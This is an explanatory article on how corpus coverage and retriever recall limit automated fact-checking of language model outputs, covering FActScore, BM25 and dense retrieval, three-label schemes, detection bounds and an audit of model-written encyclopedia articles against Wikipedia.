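# How corpus coverage and retriever quality limit the fact-checking of language model outputs

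## How does a checker compare a model's answer with a body of text?

Post-hoc fact-checking checks a language model's finished answer against evidence from outside the model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another, which does not guarantee that a date or a job title is correct. A checker therefore compares the answer with a corpus, a fixed body of text that the checker's builders trust. The corpus is usually Wikipedia, though some later systems search the web instead.

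The approach comes from attempts to automate the work of journalists who check politicians' statements. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides that work into three stages: picking out the statements worth checking, finding evidence, and giving a verdict. The first stage had to change for language models, because a single sentence in their answers can mix truths and errors. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT carried an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that about 40% of sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. One verdict per sentence would hide this mixture, so the checker first splits the answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and looks up each one.

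### From a biography to a score

One of the biographies in that study was of the performer Ylona Garcia. A sentence in it lists three television shows in which she has appeared, and spells out the full name of the first. Cut into claims (lightly reworded here) and checked against Wikipedia, it looks like this:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television shows | Supported |
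| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

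The two irrelevant claims only elaborate on claims that had already failed. They add no points but still count in the total, so the sentence scores four out of eight, or 50%.

An automatic checker replaces the people who assigned these labels with two programs, a retriever and a judge. The retriever picks a few passages from the corpus for each claim. The judge, usually a second language model, reads the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. In the simplest version, the judge's input is the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the checker compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words.

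How a checker splits an answer into claims matters because each claim usually serves as the search query. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) cite a claim extracted by an earlier method, that "his" notable film credits include *The Game*, which nobody can look up without knowing who "he" is. They also found that SAFE, a checker that searches Google, turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Easy claims like that inflate the score. People and programs also disagree about where to split an answer. When experts revised machine-generated claims for Min and colleagues, they split some further in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%.

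### FActScore

Most later checkers follow the pattern of FActScore, which Min and colleagues built around this procedure. *VeriScore* keeps its sequence of decomposing, retrieving and verifying, as does the checking in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory.

For an answer $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$, and a corpus $C$, the score is

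$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the corpus supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. A model can raise its score by declining hard questions, since refusals are excluded, or by writing less. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

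Min and colleagues deliberately based their formula on support by a source that the user considers reliable, rather than on truth, because sources can conflict and a checker needs something definite to compare with. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for a related reason, which is that in many cases the systems never assess the evidence itself. Using support in place of truth assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, that every claim counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

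Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, so Min and colleagues chose them. They drew 183 people from the database Wikidata, keeping only those with a Wikipedia page, and asked three systems for a biography of each. Human annotators labelled the claims. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored 42.5%. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, scored 71.5%.

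Human labelling cost about four dollars a biography, which was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues automated it. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023 and split each page into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each claim, the retriever returned five passages from the subject's own page. Restricting the search to that page makes it far easier, because the retriever doesn't have to find the right page among millions, but it also means the checker can't use evidence from any other page.

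The best automatic variant for each of the three systems came within two points of the human score. Because a claim wrongly passed and a claim wrongly flagged cancel out in the total, close scores are much weaker evidence that any single verdict is correct.

### How the retriever picks passages

The oldest kind of retriever still in wide use matches words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give as

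$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}.$$

Here $q$ is the query (the claim), $d$ is a passage, and the sum runs over the words they share. $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length in the corpus. The constant $k_1$ is usually between 1.2 and 2.0, and $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8.

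The first factor, $\mathrm{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$, gives rarer words more weight, where $N$ is the number of passages in the corpus and $n$ is the number that contain the word $t$. In a corpus of 20 million passages, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of about 12, and a word found in two million gets about 2. A match on "Wansapanataym" would therefore count for far more than a match on "show". The second factor increases each time the word appears in a passage, but by less each time. For a passage of average length and $k_1=1.2$, the factor is 1.0 for one occurrence and about 1.4 for two, and it never exceeds 2.2. It is lower for longer passages, since they contain more words by chance.

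BM25 takes little compute and works well for names and exact phrases, but it doesn't score a passage higher for making the same point in different words.

Dense retrieval addresses this. A neural network, the encoder, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and does the same with the claim. Training pushes texts that belong together towards similar embeddings. The retriever then ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the claim's, commonly with the cosine similarity

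$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}.$$

Because the encoder handles claims and passages separately, it can encode the whole corpus in advance and then encode only the claim at search time. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained such a system on pairs of questions and passages in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Its top 20 passages contained the answer more often than those of a strong BM25 system, by 9 to 19 percentage points.

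That advantage does not always hold. When Min and colleagues replaced their dense retriever with BM25, the checker's score for spotting unsupported claims changed by less than one point. They searched only one page, which offers few passages to choose from, so this result is weak evidence of how the retrievers would compare across a whole encyclopedia. They also used a general-purpose retriever without fine-tuning it, which would have meant training it further on pairs of claims and evidence, or on text from the field it would search.

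Hybrid retrieval combines dense retrieval with BM25. One common method is a weighted sum, $R=\alpha S+(1-\alpha)B$, where $S$ is the dense score and $B$ the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tried eleven values of $\alpha$ on 166 scientific claims and chose 0.9, which relies almost entirely on the dense score. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fake-news checker that weights BM25 at 0.6 and the dense score at 0.4. The other common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, uses ranks instead of scores. It adds up $1/(60+\text{rank})$ over the two lists, so a passage near the top of both ranks high in the combined list.

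Combining dense retrieval with BM25 can improve results only slightly. In the study by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, the five top-ranked sentences included evidence for 94.0% of claims with the chosen hybrid, 93.4% with dense retrieval alone and 92.8% with BM25 alone. With 166 claims in the test, the hybrid found evidence for one more claim than dense retrieval and two more than BM25. The task was also fairly easy, because the right document was already known and the retriever only had to find the right sentence in it.

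Many systems then rerank the passages they retrieve. A cross-encoder reads the claim and one passage together, as a single text, and scores the passage's relevance. It can pick up relations between the two that separate embeddings miss, but the full network must run for every pair, which is impractical for millions of passages. A fast retriever therefore selects a smaller set of candidates first, and the cross-encoder reorders them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, collect at most 40 candidates per search and pass at most eight to the judge. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews against the manuscript under review, the reranker cuts 20 candidates to ten.

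Checkers give the judge only a few passages per claim, partly to limit how much it has to read. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 claims, so at five passages per claim the judge has to read up to 44,000 tokens to check one biography. Later passages also tend to be less useful. When Song and colleagues had people go through the top ten Google results for each of 320 claims, the first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth did so 13.3% of the time. Extra passages can also cause wrong verdicts. In about one in six of the 30 wrong verdicts that Min and colleagues examined, the judge erred because of other passages and gave the correct verdict when it saw only the right one.

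### Coverage and retrieval recall

A checker can thus come away empty-handed for two quite different reasons, and two quantities keep them apart. Coverage is the share of claims for which the corpus contains text that settles them, one way or the other. Retrieval recall is the share of cases in which evidence that is in the corpus is among the passages returned:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{claims that the corpus settles}}{\text{all claims}}$$

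$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{settled claims whose evidence the retriever returns}}{\text{claims that the corpus settles}}$$

ChatGPT correctly wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. Google Books lists the memoir, but Min and colleagues found no mention of it in Wikipedia. Because of this gap in coverage, no search of Wikipedia, however good, would have found evidence for the claim.

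PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore belonged to the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on *Românul* lists him among the staff, but his own page does not mention it. The human annotator missed the listing and marked the claim as unsupported, and a retriever confined to Arbore's page would miss it too. This is a failure of recall if the corpus is all of Wikipedia, but a failure of coverage if the corpus is defined as the single page that FActScore searches. A wider search of Wikipedia would be enough to support the claim about Arbore, whereas a larger corpus would have helped with Wardere's memoir.

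Published recall figures need careful reading because papers define recall differently. Most report recall@k, where k is the number of passages returned. Xu and colleagues define it as the fraction of all relevant documents that appear in the top k, while Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues count a success if at least one relevant sentence appears. The difference matters for claims that depend on several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues use the constructed example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To decide it, a judge needs passages stating that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. Retrieving only the first of these counts as a full success under the looser definition, even though the judge still cannot decide the claim.

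Recall also rises, almost by definition, with k, the number of sentences retrieved. In the experiment on scientific claims, it rose from 56% with one sentence to 84% with three and 94% with five.

### Two labels or three

FActScore's automatic judge has two labels, and it uses "Not-supported" both when Wikipedia contradicts a claim and when Wikipedia contains nothing on it. A wrong birth date and Wardere's real memoir therefore get the same label. The three-label scheme separates these cases by marking each claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Here "undecided" covers what papers call "unverifiable", "inconclusive" or "not enough information".

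This scheme is older than FActScore, and the main fact-checking benchmarks use some form of it. They pair claims written by people rather than models with gold evidence. Gold evidence is the set of passages that annotators marked as settling each claim, and it is needed to measure recall.

In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia sentences, many made by negating the original sentence or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When they labelled a claim supported or refuted, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

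The AVeriTeC dataset (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the web written as questions and answers. It adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. It also comes with about 1,000 web articles per claim for systems that work offline (*ClaimCheck*, 2025).

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents SciFact, a dataset that pairs 1,409 expert-written scientific claims with a corpus of 5,183 research abstracts. Its labels record whether an abstract supports a claim, refutes it, or provides no information about it. They don't record whether the claim is true, because judging that would take a systematic review.

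Gold evidence is also incomplete. In a check on FEVER, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. The regular annotators had recorded 72% of the sentences the experts found. A retriever can therefore be marked down for returning a good passage that the regular annotators missed.

Calling a claim refuted also requires stronger evidence than everyday usage would suggest. Thorne and colleagues advised labeling the claim that Shakira is Canadian as lacking enough information, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. They reserved "refuted" for cases with more explicit evidence, such as a sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship.

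Song and colleagues started with three labels for text written by models. Their annotators compared 320 claims from model answers with Google results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, the researchers merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class for the rest of their experiments. Nearly 94% of the claims in that class were ones that the search results neither supported nor contradicted.

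## Why do coverage and recall put a ceiling on what can be detected?

Suppose a model writes that an actor won an award in 2015, when he won it in 2014. To catch the error, a checker needs a passage with the right year. The corpus has to contain that passage, the retriever has to return it, and the judge has to detect the conflict. A better judge improves only the last of these steps.

Let $k$ be the probability that the corpus contains text contradicting a false claim. Let $r$ be the probability that the retriever returns this text when the corpus contains it, and $j$ the probability that the judge then recognises the contradiction. A checker that follows the contradiction rule flags a claim only if retrieved text contradicts it. It therefore catches this share of the false claims:

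$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{false})=k\,r\,j\;\le\;k\,r.$$

A perfect judge has $j=1$ and catches exactly $kr$. The formula holds even if the steps aren't independent, for example when obscure subjects have both thin coverage and poor retrieval. This is because $r$ applies only to claims whose relevant text is in the corpus, and $j$ only to claims whose text is retrieved.

For true claims, let $k'$ be the probability that the corpus contains supporting text, and $r'$ the probability that the retriever returns it. These can differ from $k$ and $r$, partly because text that contradicts a false claim may share few words with it. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, a sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which doesn't mention Hawaii.

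The missing-support rule, which FActScore follows, flags a claim whenever no retrieved text supports it. A true claim escapes the flag only if supporting text exists, arrives and convinces the judge (with probability $j'$), so

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{true})=1-k'r'j'\;\ge\;1-k'r'.$$

About 17% of the claims in FEVER need evidence from more than one sentence. If a claim needs two passages and the retriever finds each independently with probability 0.9, it finds both with probability only 0.81.

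### Why changing the rule doesn't help

With a perfect judge and an accurate corpus, every refuted claim is false and every supported claim is true. A share $1-kr$ of the false claims and $1-k'r'$ of the true ones remain undecided. The contradiction rule lets all the undecided claims through, while the missing-support rule flags them all.

A checker could also compromise by flagging a random fraction $\varphi$ of the undecided claims. It would then miss a share $M=(1-\varphi)(1-kr)$ of the false claims and wrongly flag a share $W=\varphi(1-k'r')$ of the true ones. Eliminating $\varphi$ gives

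$$\frac{M}{1-kr}+\frac{W}{1-k'r'}=1.$$

Reducing either error therefore raises the other in a fixed proportion. To reduce both, the checker needs better coverage, better recall, or some other information about which undecided claims are false.

In an invented example, a perfect judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The corpus contradicts 60 of the false claims ($k=0.6$) and supports 720 of the 900 true ones ($k'=0.8$), and recall is 0.9 for both. The retriever therefore returns contradicting text for 54 false claims and supporting text for 648 true ones, which leaves 46 false and 252 true claims undecided.

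| Rule | Recall | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.9 | 54 | 0 | 100% |
| Missing support | 0.9 | 100 | 252 | 28% |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Missing support | 1.0 | 100 | 180 | 36% |

A perfect retriever would catch only six more false claims under the contradiction rule. Complete coverage with recall still at 0.9 would catch 36 more, because coverage of false claims is lower than recall in this example. Flagging a random half of the undecided claims would catch 77 false claims and wrongly flag 126 true ones.

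The 28% figure also depends on how many of the claims are false. If 500 of the 1,000 were false, the missing-support rule would flag all 500 and also 140 true claims, so 78% of its flags would be correct. As models make fewer errors, a growing share of this rule's flags will fall on true claims, even if the checker stays the same.

### When the judge already knows the answer

So far, the judge has used only the passages it is given. Real judges are language models that have memorised a great deal of text, which they can also use to assess claims that the passages leave undecided. Suppose that, by doing so, the judge flags a share $g$ of the undecided false claims and a share $h$ of the undecided true ones. Under the contradiction rule, detection rises from $kr$ to $kr+(1-kr)g$, and the checker now wrongly flags $(1-k'r')h$ of the true claims. With $g=0.5$ and $h=0.1$, the checker in the example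 would catch 77 false claims and wrongly flag about 25 true ones, compared with 126 wrong flags when random flagging was used to catch the same number.

How much this helps depends on how far $g$ exceeds $h$. Some facts will be in neither the passages nor the judge's memory, which *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls a "closed-world limit". A judge that must still give a verdict relies on its prior expectations and may mark down a valid answer because it is unfamiliar.

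Min and colleagues removed the retriever and asked ChatGPT whether each claim was true or false, to test how well it could judge claims from memory. They scored its answers with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of its flags that were right and the share of unsupported claims that it flagged.

| Author of the claims | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with retrieval | Flagging every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
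| InstructGPT | 40.0 | 87.5 | 71.4 |
| ChatGPT | 25.4 | 80.2 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 25.4 | 65.8 | 30.9 |

When ChatGPT checked claims from memory, it did worse than a program that flags everything. It rated 82.1% of InstructGPT's claims as supported, while humans rated only 42.5% as supported. ChatGPT therefore flagged about 18% of the claims when about 57% were unsupported, so it can't have caught more than roughly three in ten of the unsupported claims.

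The labels show only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, so the test counts it as an error when ChatGPT accepts a true claim that Wikipedia lacks. This probably explains little of the gap, because when Min and colleagues checked 30 claims labeled unsupported about little-known people against the whole web, they found support for only three.

A judge's learned associations can also push detection below $kr$. A smaller judge in the same study accepted the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh, whom Wikipedia describes as a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. It did so with and without retrieved passages. Min and colleagues attribute the mistake to an association between the name and the nationality.

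Other judges of that period also did much better with evidence. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, asked Google's FLAN-T5 to classify FEVER claims as factual or unfactual. It was right 93.8% of the time with retrieved evidence and 74.4% without. On claims that people had written to fool each other in a game, the figures were 82.0% and 59.5%.

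Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a much stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, they gave it the same prompt with three kinds of input, using samples from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media climate claims with scientific abstracts.

| What the judge received | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
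|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| The claim and passages from a word-matching retriever | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The claim and gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the judge labelled 51 claims correctly from the claim alone, but only 24 when it was also given the retrieved passages. It probably relied on irrelevant passages, or labelled claims undecided because the passages didn't settle them. $kr$ limits how many correct verdicts a checker can base on evidence, but a strong judge may be right far more often than that from the claim alone.

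This doesn't show that strong judges can do without a corpus. The samples are small, and gold evidence added only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. The wording of a claim also partly predicts its verdict. A simple statistical classifier trained on other labelled claims reached 55% on the full AVeriTeC test set and 60% on ClimateCheck using only the claims' wording. Claude's training data may also have included some of the verdicts that fact-checkers had published on the AVeriTeC claims.

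A model's memory tends to be less reliable on obscure subjects. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compares how well small judges grade short answers with and without retrieved passages. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, retrieval raised the accuracy of one eight-billion-parameter judge from 71% to 84%. On PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, it raised the same judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. This judge is far weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, so the size of these gains may not carry over to Opus.

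Language models also seem to make fine distinctions poorly from memory. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models to reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, standard models scored an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, averaged over the ratings. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best reached 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that received the right summary only had to copy the rating.

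These results suggest that memory helps most with claims that many sources have repeated, which a large corpus is likely to cover anyway. For an obscure person's career, $k$, $r$ and $g$ are probably all lower.

### Using the judge's memory or ruling it out

Some researchers check facts without a corpus. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) train small classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it processes a claim. Across nine datasets and three models, methods that use internal activations generally did better than methods that use the model's output probabilities. Gaps in a corpus can't affect such a checker, but it can't cite a passage to support its verdict, and it is limited to what the model learned in training.

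Other designers try to stop the judge from using its memory. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a judge prompt that includes the instruction "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge" and a rule to treat claims with missing or partial evidence as undecided. If the judge obeys, $g$ and $h$ are both zero and the bound applies in full. The designer gives up some correct verdicts so that a reader can trace every remaining one to a passage. Pavlíček and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a verdict without a passage behind it is of little use to a reader, however often it is right.

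But an instruction may not be enough to achieve this. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compares a judge's internal state when it has a document to check against with its state when it is prompted for general knowledge. As evidence is removed, an ordinary judge drifts towards the general-knowledge state. The paper's proposed method reduces this drift, though less clearly on claims about the climate.

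A judge's memory can also conflict with the retrieved evidence, for instance when a fact has changed since the judge was trained. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) finds that judges differ systematically in how they resolve such conflicts, and that accuracy alone doesn't reveal the difference. Two checkers with the same accuracy may therefore depend on their corpus to very different degrees.

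### Misleading passages and errors in the corpus

A careless judge can push the number of wrong flags below the lower bound. If the judge in the 1,000-claim example mistakes an irrelevant passage for support in one in five undecided cases, the missing-support rule wrongly flags about 202 true claims instead of 252, but it also lets nine false claims through. Flagging a random four fifths of the undecided claims would have the same effect, so the checker is no better at telling true claims from false ones. If the judge instead mistakes irrelevant passages for contradictions, the contradiction rule can catch more than $kr$ of the false claims by luck, but it will also flag true ones.

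Guan and colleagues found that irrelevant evidence easily misled ChatGPT when it acted as the judge. When the retriever could draw on all of Wikipedia, the judge that Pavlíček and colleagues tested often gave a firm verdict on claims that annotators had labelled undecided.

Errors in the corpus are a different problem, because even a perfect judge will accept a false claim that the corpus supports. The missing-support rule catches all 100 false claims in the example only because its corpus contains no errors. Wikipedia contains some. Thorne and colleagues found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. Min and colleagues found a passage crediting the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for his directing debut, *Kick*, while a table in Wikipedia correctly listed one. A claim that repeats this passage will pass under either rule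 if the retriever returns the passage without the table.

Such cases seem to be rare. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, and the Nadiadwala passage was the only such case. Thorne and colleagues reviewed 961 of their system's errors and found new evidence contradicting the gold evidence in five. Some of those five came from confusing two subjects with similar names. But both samples contain only claims that had already failed a check, so they don't measure how often Wikipedia supports a false claim that passes.

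### Estimating the ceiling with a perfect judge

Researchers can estimate the ceiling for a given retriever by replacing the judge with an imaginary perfect one, known as an oracle. This takes a benchmark with gold evidence. In the original FEVER experiments, the oracle labelled a supported or refuted claim correctly only if the retriever had returned all the documents needed to settle it. It always labelled undecided claims correctly. Thorne and colleagues computed its accuracy for different numbers of retrieved documents:

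| Documents retrieved | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with complete evidence | 25.31% | 55.30% | 65.86% | 75.92% | 86.59% |
| Oracle accuracy | 50.21% | 70.20% | 77.24% | 83.95% | 91.06% |

The three labels were equally common in these tests. If $R$ is the share of supported and refuted claims with complete evidence, the oracle's accuracy is

$$\text{oracle accuracy}=\tfrac13+\tfrac23R.$$

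The first term comes from the undecided claims, which the oracle gets right whatever the retriever does, so a retriever that returned nothing would still score 33%. $R$ is a better measure of how many false claims a checker could catch. Every refuted claim in FEVER has gold evidence in Wikipedia, so $k=1$ and the bound $kr$ reduces to recall. With five documents, the checker could catch about 55% of the refuted claims, assuming that recall is similar for refuted and supported claims.

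The full system then kept only the five sentences in those documents that best matched the claim. This lowered $R$ to 44.22% and the oracle's accuracy to 62.81%, so even a perfect judge would have gotten more than a third of the claims wrong. With its real judge, the system got 32.57% of claims right, counting a supported or refuted verdict as right only if it came with correct evidence.

Raising the ceiling doesn't always improve a checker. When Thorne and colleagues skipped sentence selection and gave the judge all five documents, the evidence was more complete, but the share of correct labels fell from 52.09% to 41.57%. Their 2018 judge couldn't process that much text well. A stronger judge might use it better, so the amount of evidence worth retrieving depends partly on the quality of the judge.

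Oracle accuracy can also be too low, because gold evidence is incomplete. In 21.85% of the 961 errors that Thorne and colleagues reviewed, their system had found valid evidence that the annotators had not recorded. In the competition that followed, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), annotators reviewed the new evidence that competing systems found, and the organisers used it to extend the test set. In 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues' judge labelled 56 of 66 FEVER claims correctly, although it had received the complete gold evidence for only 54. Unrecorded evidence may explain the difference, but so may the judge's memory.

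Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retriever instead of the judge, using gold evidence to measure how much accuracy perfect retrieval would add. Two of Meta's Llama models gained between 14 and 22 percentage points across four datasets.

Neither method can measure coverage for model-written text. FEVER's supported and refuted claims all have evidence in Wikipedia by design, but a language model can write about things Wikipedia never mentions. For those claims, $k$ and $k'$ are unknown until someone looks them up.

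## How much of what models say can Wikipedia settle?

For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 1,008,947 encyclopedia articles between January and March 2026 without access to any source. They then checked claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia.

The model also chose the subjects. It began with an article on Vannevar Bush, who headed American military research during the Second World War, and marked the names in it that might deserve their own articles. It then wrote those articles, marked the names in them, and repeated the process. The system dropped generic terms such as "engineer" and merged duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", which reduced 70 million links to 1.06 million subjects. About 96% of these subjects are four or more steps from Bush.

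The judge, another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article. The checker then fetched the Wikipedia page with the subject's name, following redirects, and gave the judge the whole page. This avoided the need for a retriever, which could have missed relevant passages on the page. The judge could label a claim refuted only if the page contained a statement incompatible with it.

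| Steps from the first subject | Subjects sampled | Subjects with a page | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 200 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 200 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

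The last three columns cover only subjects that have a page. The first row covers only ten articles, so its 2.0% is about two claims. Even without that row, the trend holds, since the undecided share tripled between the second step and the sixth while the refuted share hardly changed.

Saeed and Razniewski don't combine the results for subjects with and without pages, but we can do so roughly by assuming that every article contributes the same number of claims. This is nearly true of the articles they audited, for which a second *LLMPEDIA* paper, from September 2026, counts 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. If a subject has no page, all its claims are undecided. Wikipedia then supports about 39% of the claims in the random sample (0.567 × 68.4%), refutes 0.7% and leaves about 60% undecided. For subjects six steps from Bush, about 71% of claims are undecided.

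Even these figures may overstate how well supported the articles are. GPT-5-mini's first 120,000 articles averaged 885 words, which is about 200 claims at the density of ChatGPT's biographies, so the ten claims the judge checked are probably a small part of an article. Min and colleagues found that claims towards the end of a biography were supported less often than those at the start. If the judge took most of its ten claims from the opening paragraphs, it checked the ones more likely to be supported.

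### How reliable are the verdicts?

Saeed and Razniewski asked a human expert to review 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind. The expert agreed with 88% of the supported verdicts, 94% of the undecided ones and 82% of the refuted ones. The last figure amounts to 27 of 33 claims, which conflicts with the statement in *LLMPEDIA* that the expert labelled only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted. Either way, the judge sometimes treated missing evidence as contradiction, despite instructions not to, which included worked examples.

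Mistakes in the other direction could matter more, because the random sample has about 25 undecided claims for every refuted one. The expert disagreed with two of the 33 undecided verdicts. If the page contradicted just one of those two claims, and the same proportion of undecided claims across the sample were also contradicted, the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%. A check of 33 claims is too small to rule this out.

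The checker also reads only the subject's own page, so it counts a fact as undecided even when Wikipedia states it on another page, as with Zamfir Arbore's place on the staff of *Românul*. The 60% is therefore the share of claims that can't be settled from subjects' own pages. The whole of Wikipedia would settle more, but nobody searched the rest of it for these claims, so how many more is unknown.

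### Are the undecided claims true?

GPT-5-mini's 68.4% is more than 21 points below its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Saeed and Razniewski call the difference "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem" (a hallucination is a statement that a model makes up). They point out that the refuted share stays at or below 2% at every distance from Bush, and that the supported share of the claims Wikipedia settles falls only from 97.9% to 96.5%. The undecided share, however, rises as fewer subjects have pages. They conclude that the model remains accurate farther from Bush, but Wikipedia has less evidence to check it against.

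The trouble is that a low refuted share is what the ceiling predicts whether the undecided claims are true or invented. Let $f$ be the share of claims that are false. Since the judge sees the whole page, $r$ is 1, and

$$\text{refuted share}=f\,k\,j,$$

where $k$ is again the probability that the corpus, here a single page, contradicts a false claim, and $j$ the probability that the judge notices. With a perfect judge, the observed 1.2% fits 1.2% false claims if the page contradicts every one of them. It fits 12% if the page contradicts one in ten, and 30% if it contradicts one in 25. The table alone can't narrow this range. On subjects with a page, and assuming that the page and the judge make no mistakes, anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7% of the claims could be false.

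The flat trend doesn't show that the model stays equally accurate farther from Bush, either. Suppose 5% of the claims two steps away were false and pages contradicted 22% of those, while six steps away 20% were false but thinner pages contradicted only 5% of those. The refuted shares would be 1.1% and 1.0%, as in the table, even though the model had become four times as likely to be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. A short page on a minor official may give only his dates and office, so it wouldn't contradict an invented degree or prize.

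Missing pages can't explain the whole rise in undecided claims, because the rise also appears among subjects that have a page. Either the pages on obscure subjects contain less information, the model invents more about those subjects, or both.

*LLMPEDIA* also reports a pilot run of 5,000 articles with the same settings, in which the judge left only 6.0% of the claims undecided and refuted 4.5%, nearly four times the share refuted in the random sample. We would expect this if fuller Wikipedia pages contradict false claims that thinner pages don't cover. But when GPT-5-mini wrote articles on about 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, the judge refuted only 0.8% of the claims and left 13.3% undecided. Pages like these should contradict a good share of false claims, so the model probably makes few mistakes on famous subjects, though it may still make many on obscure ones.

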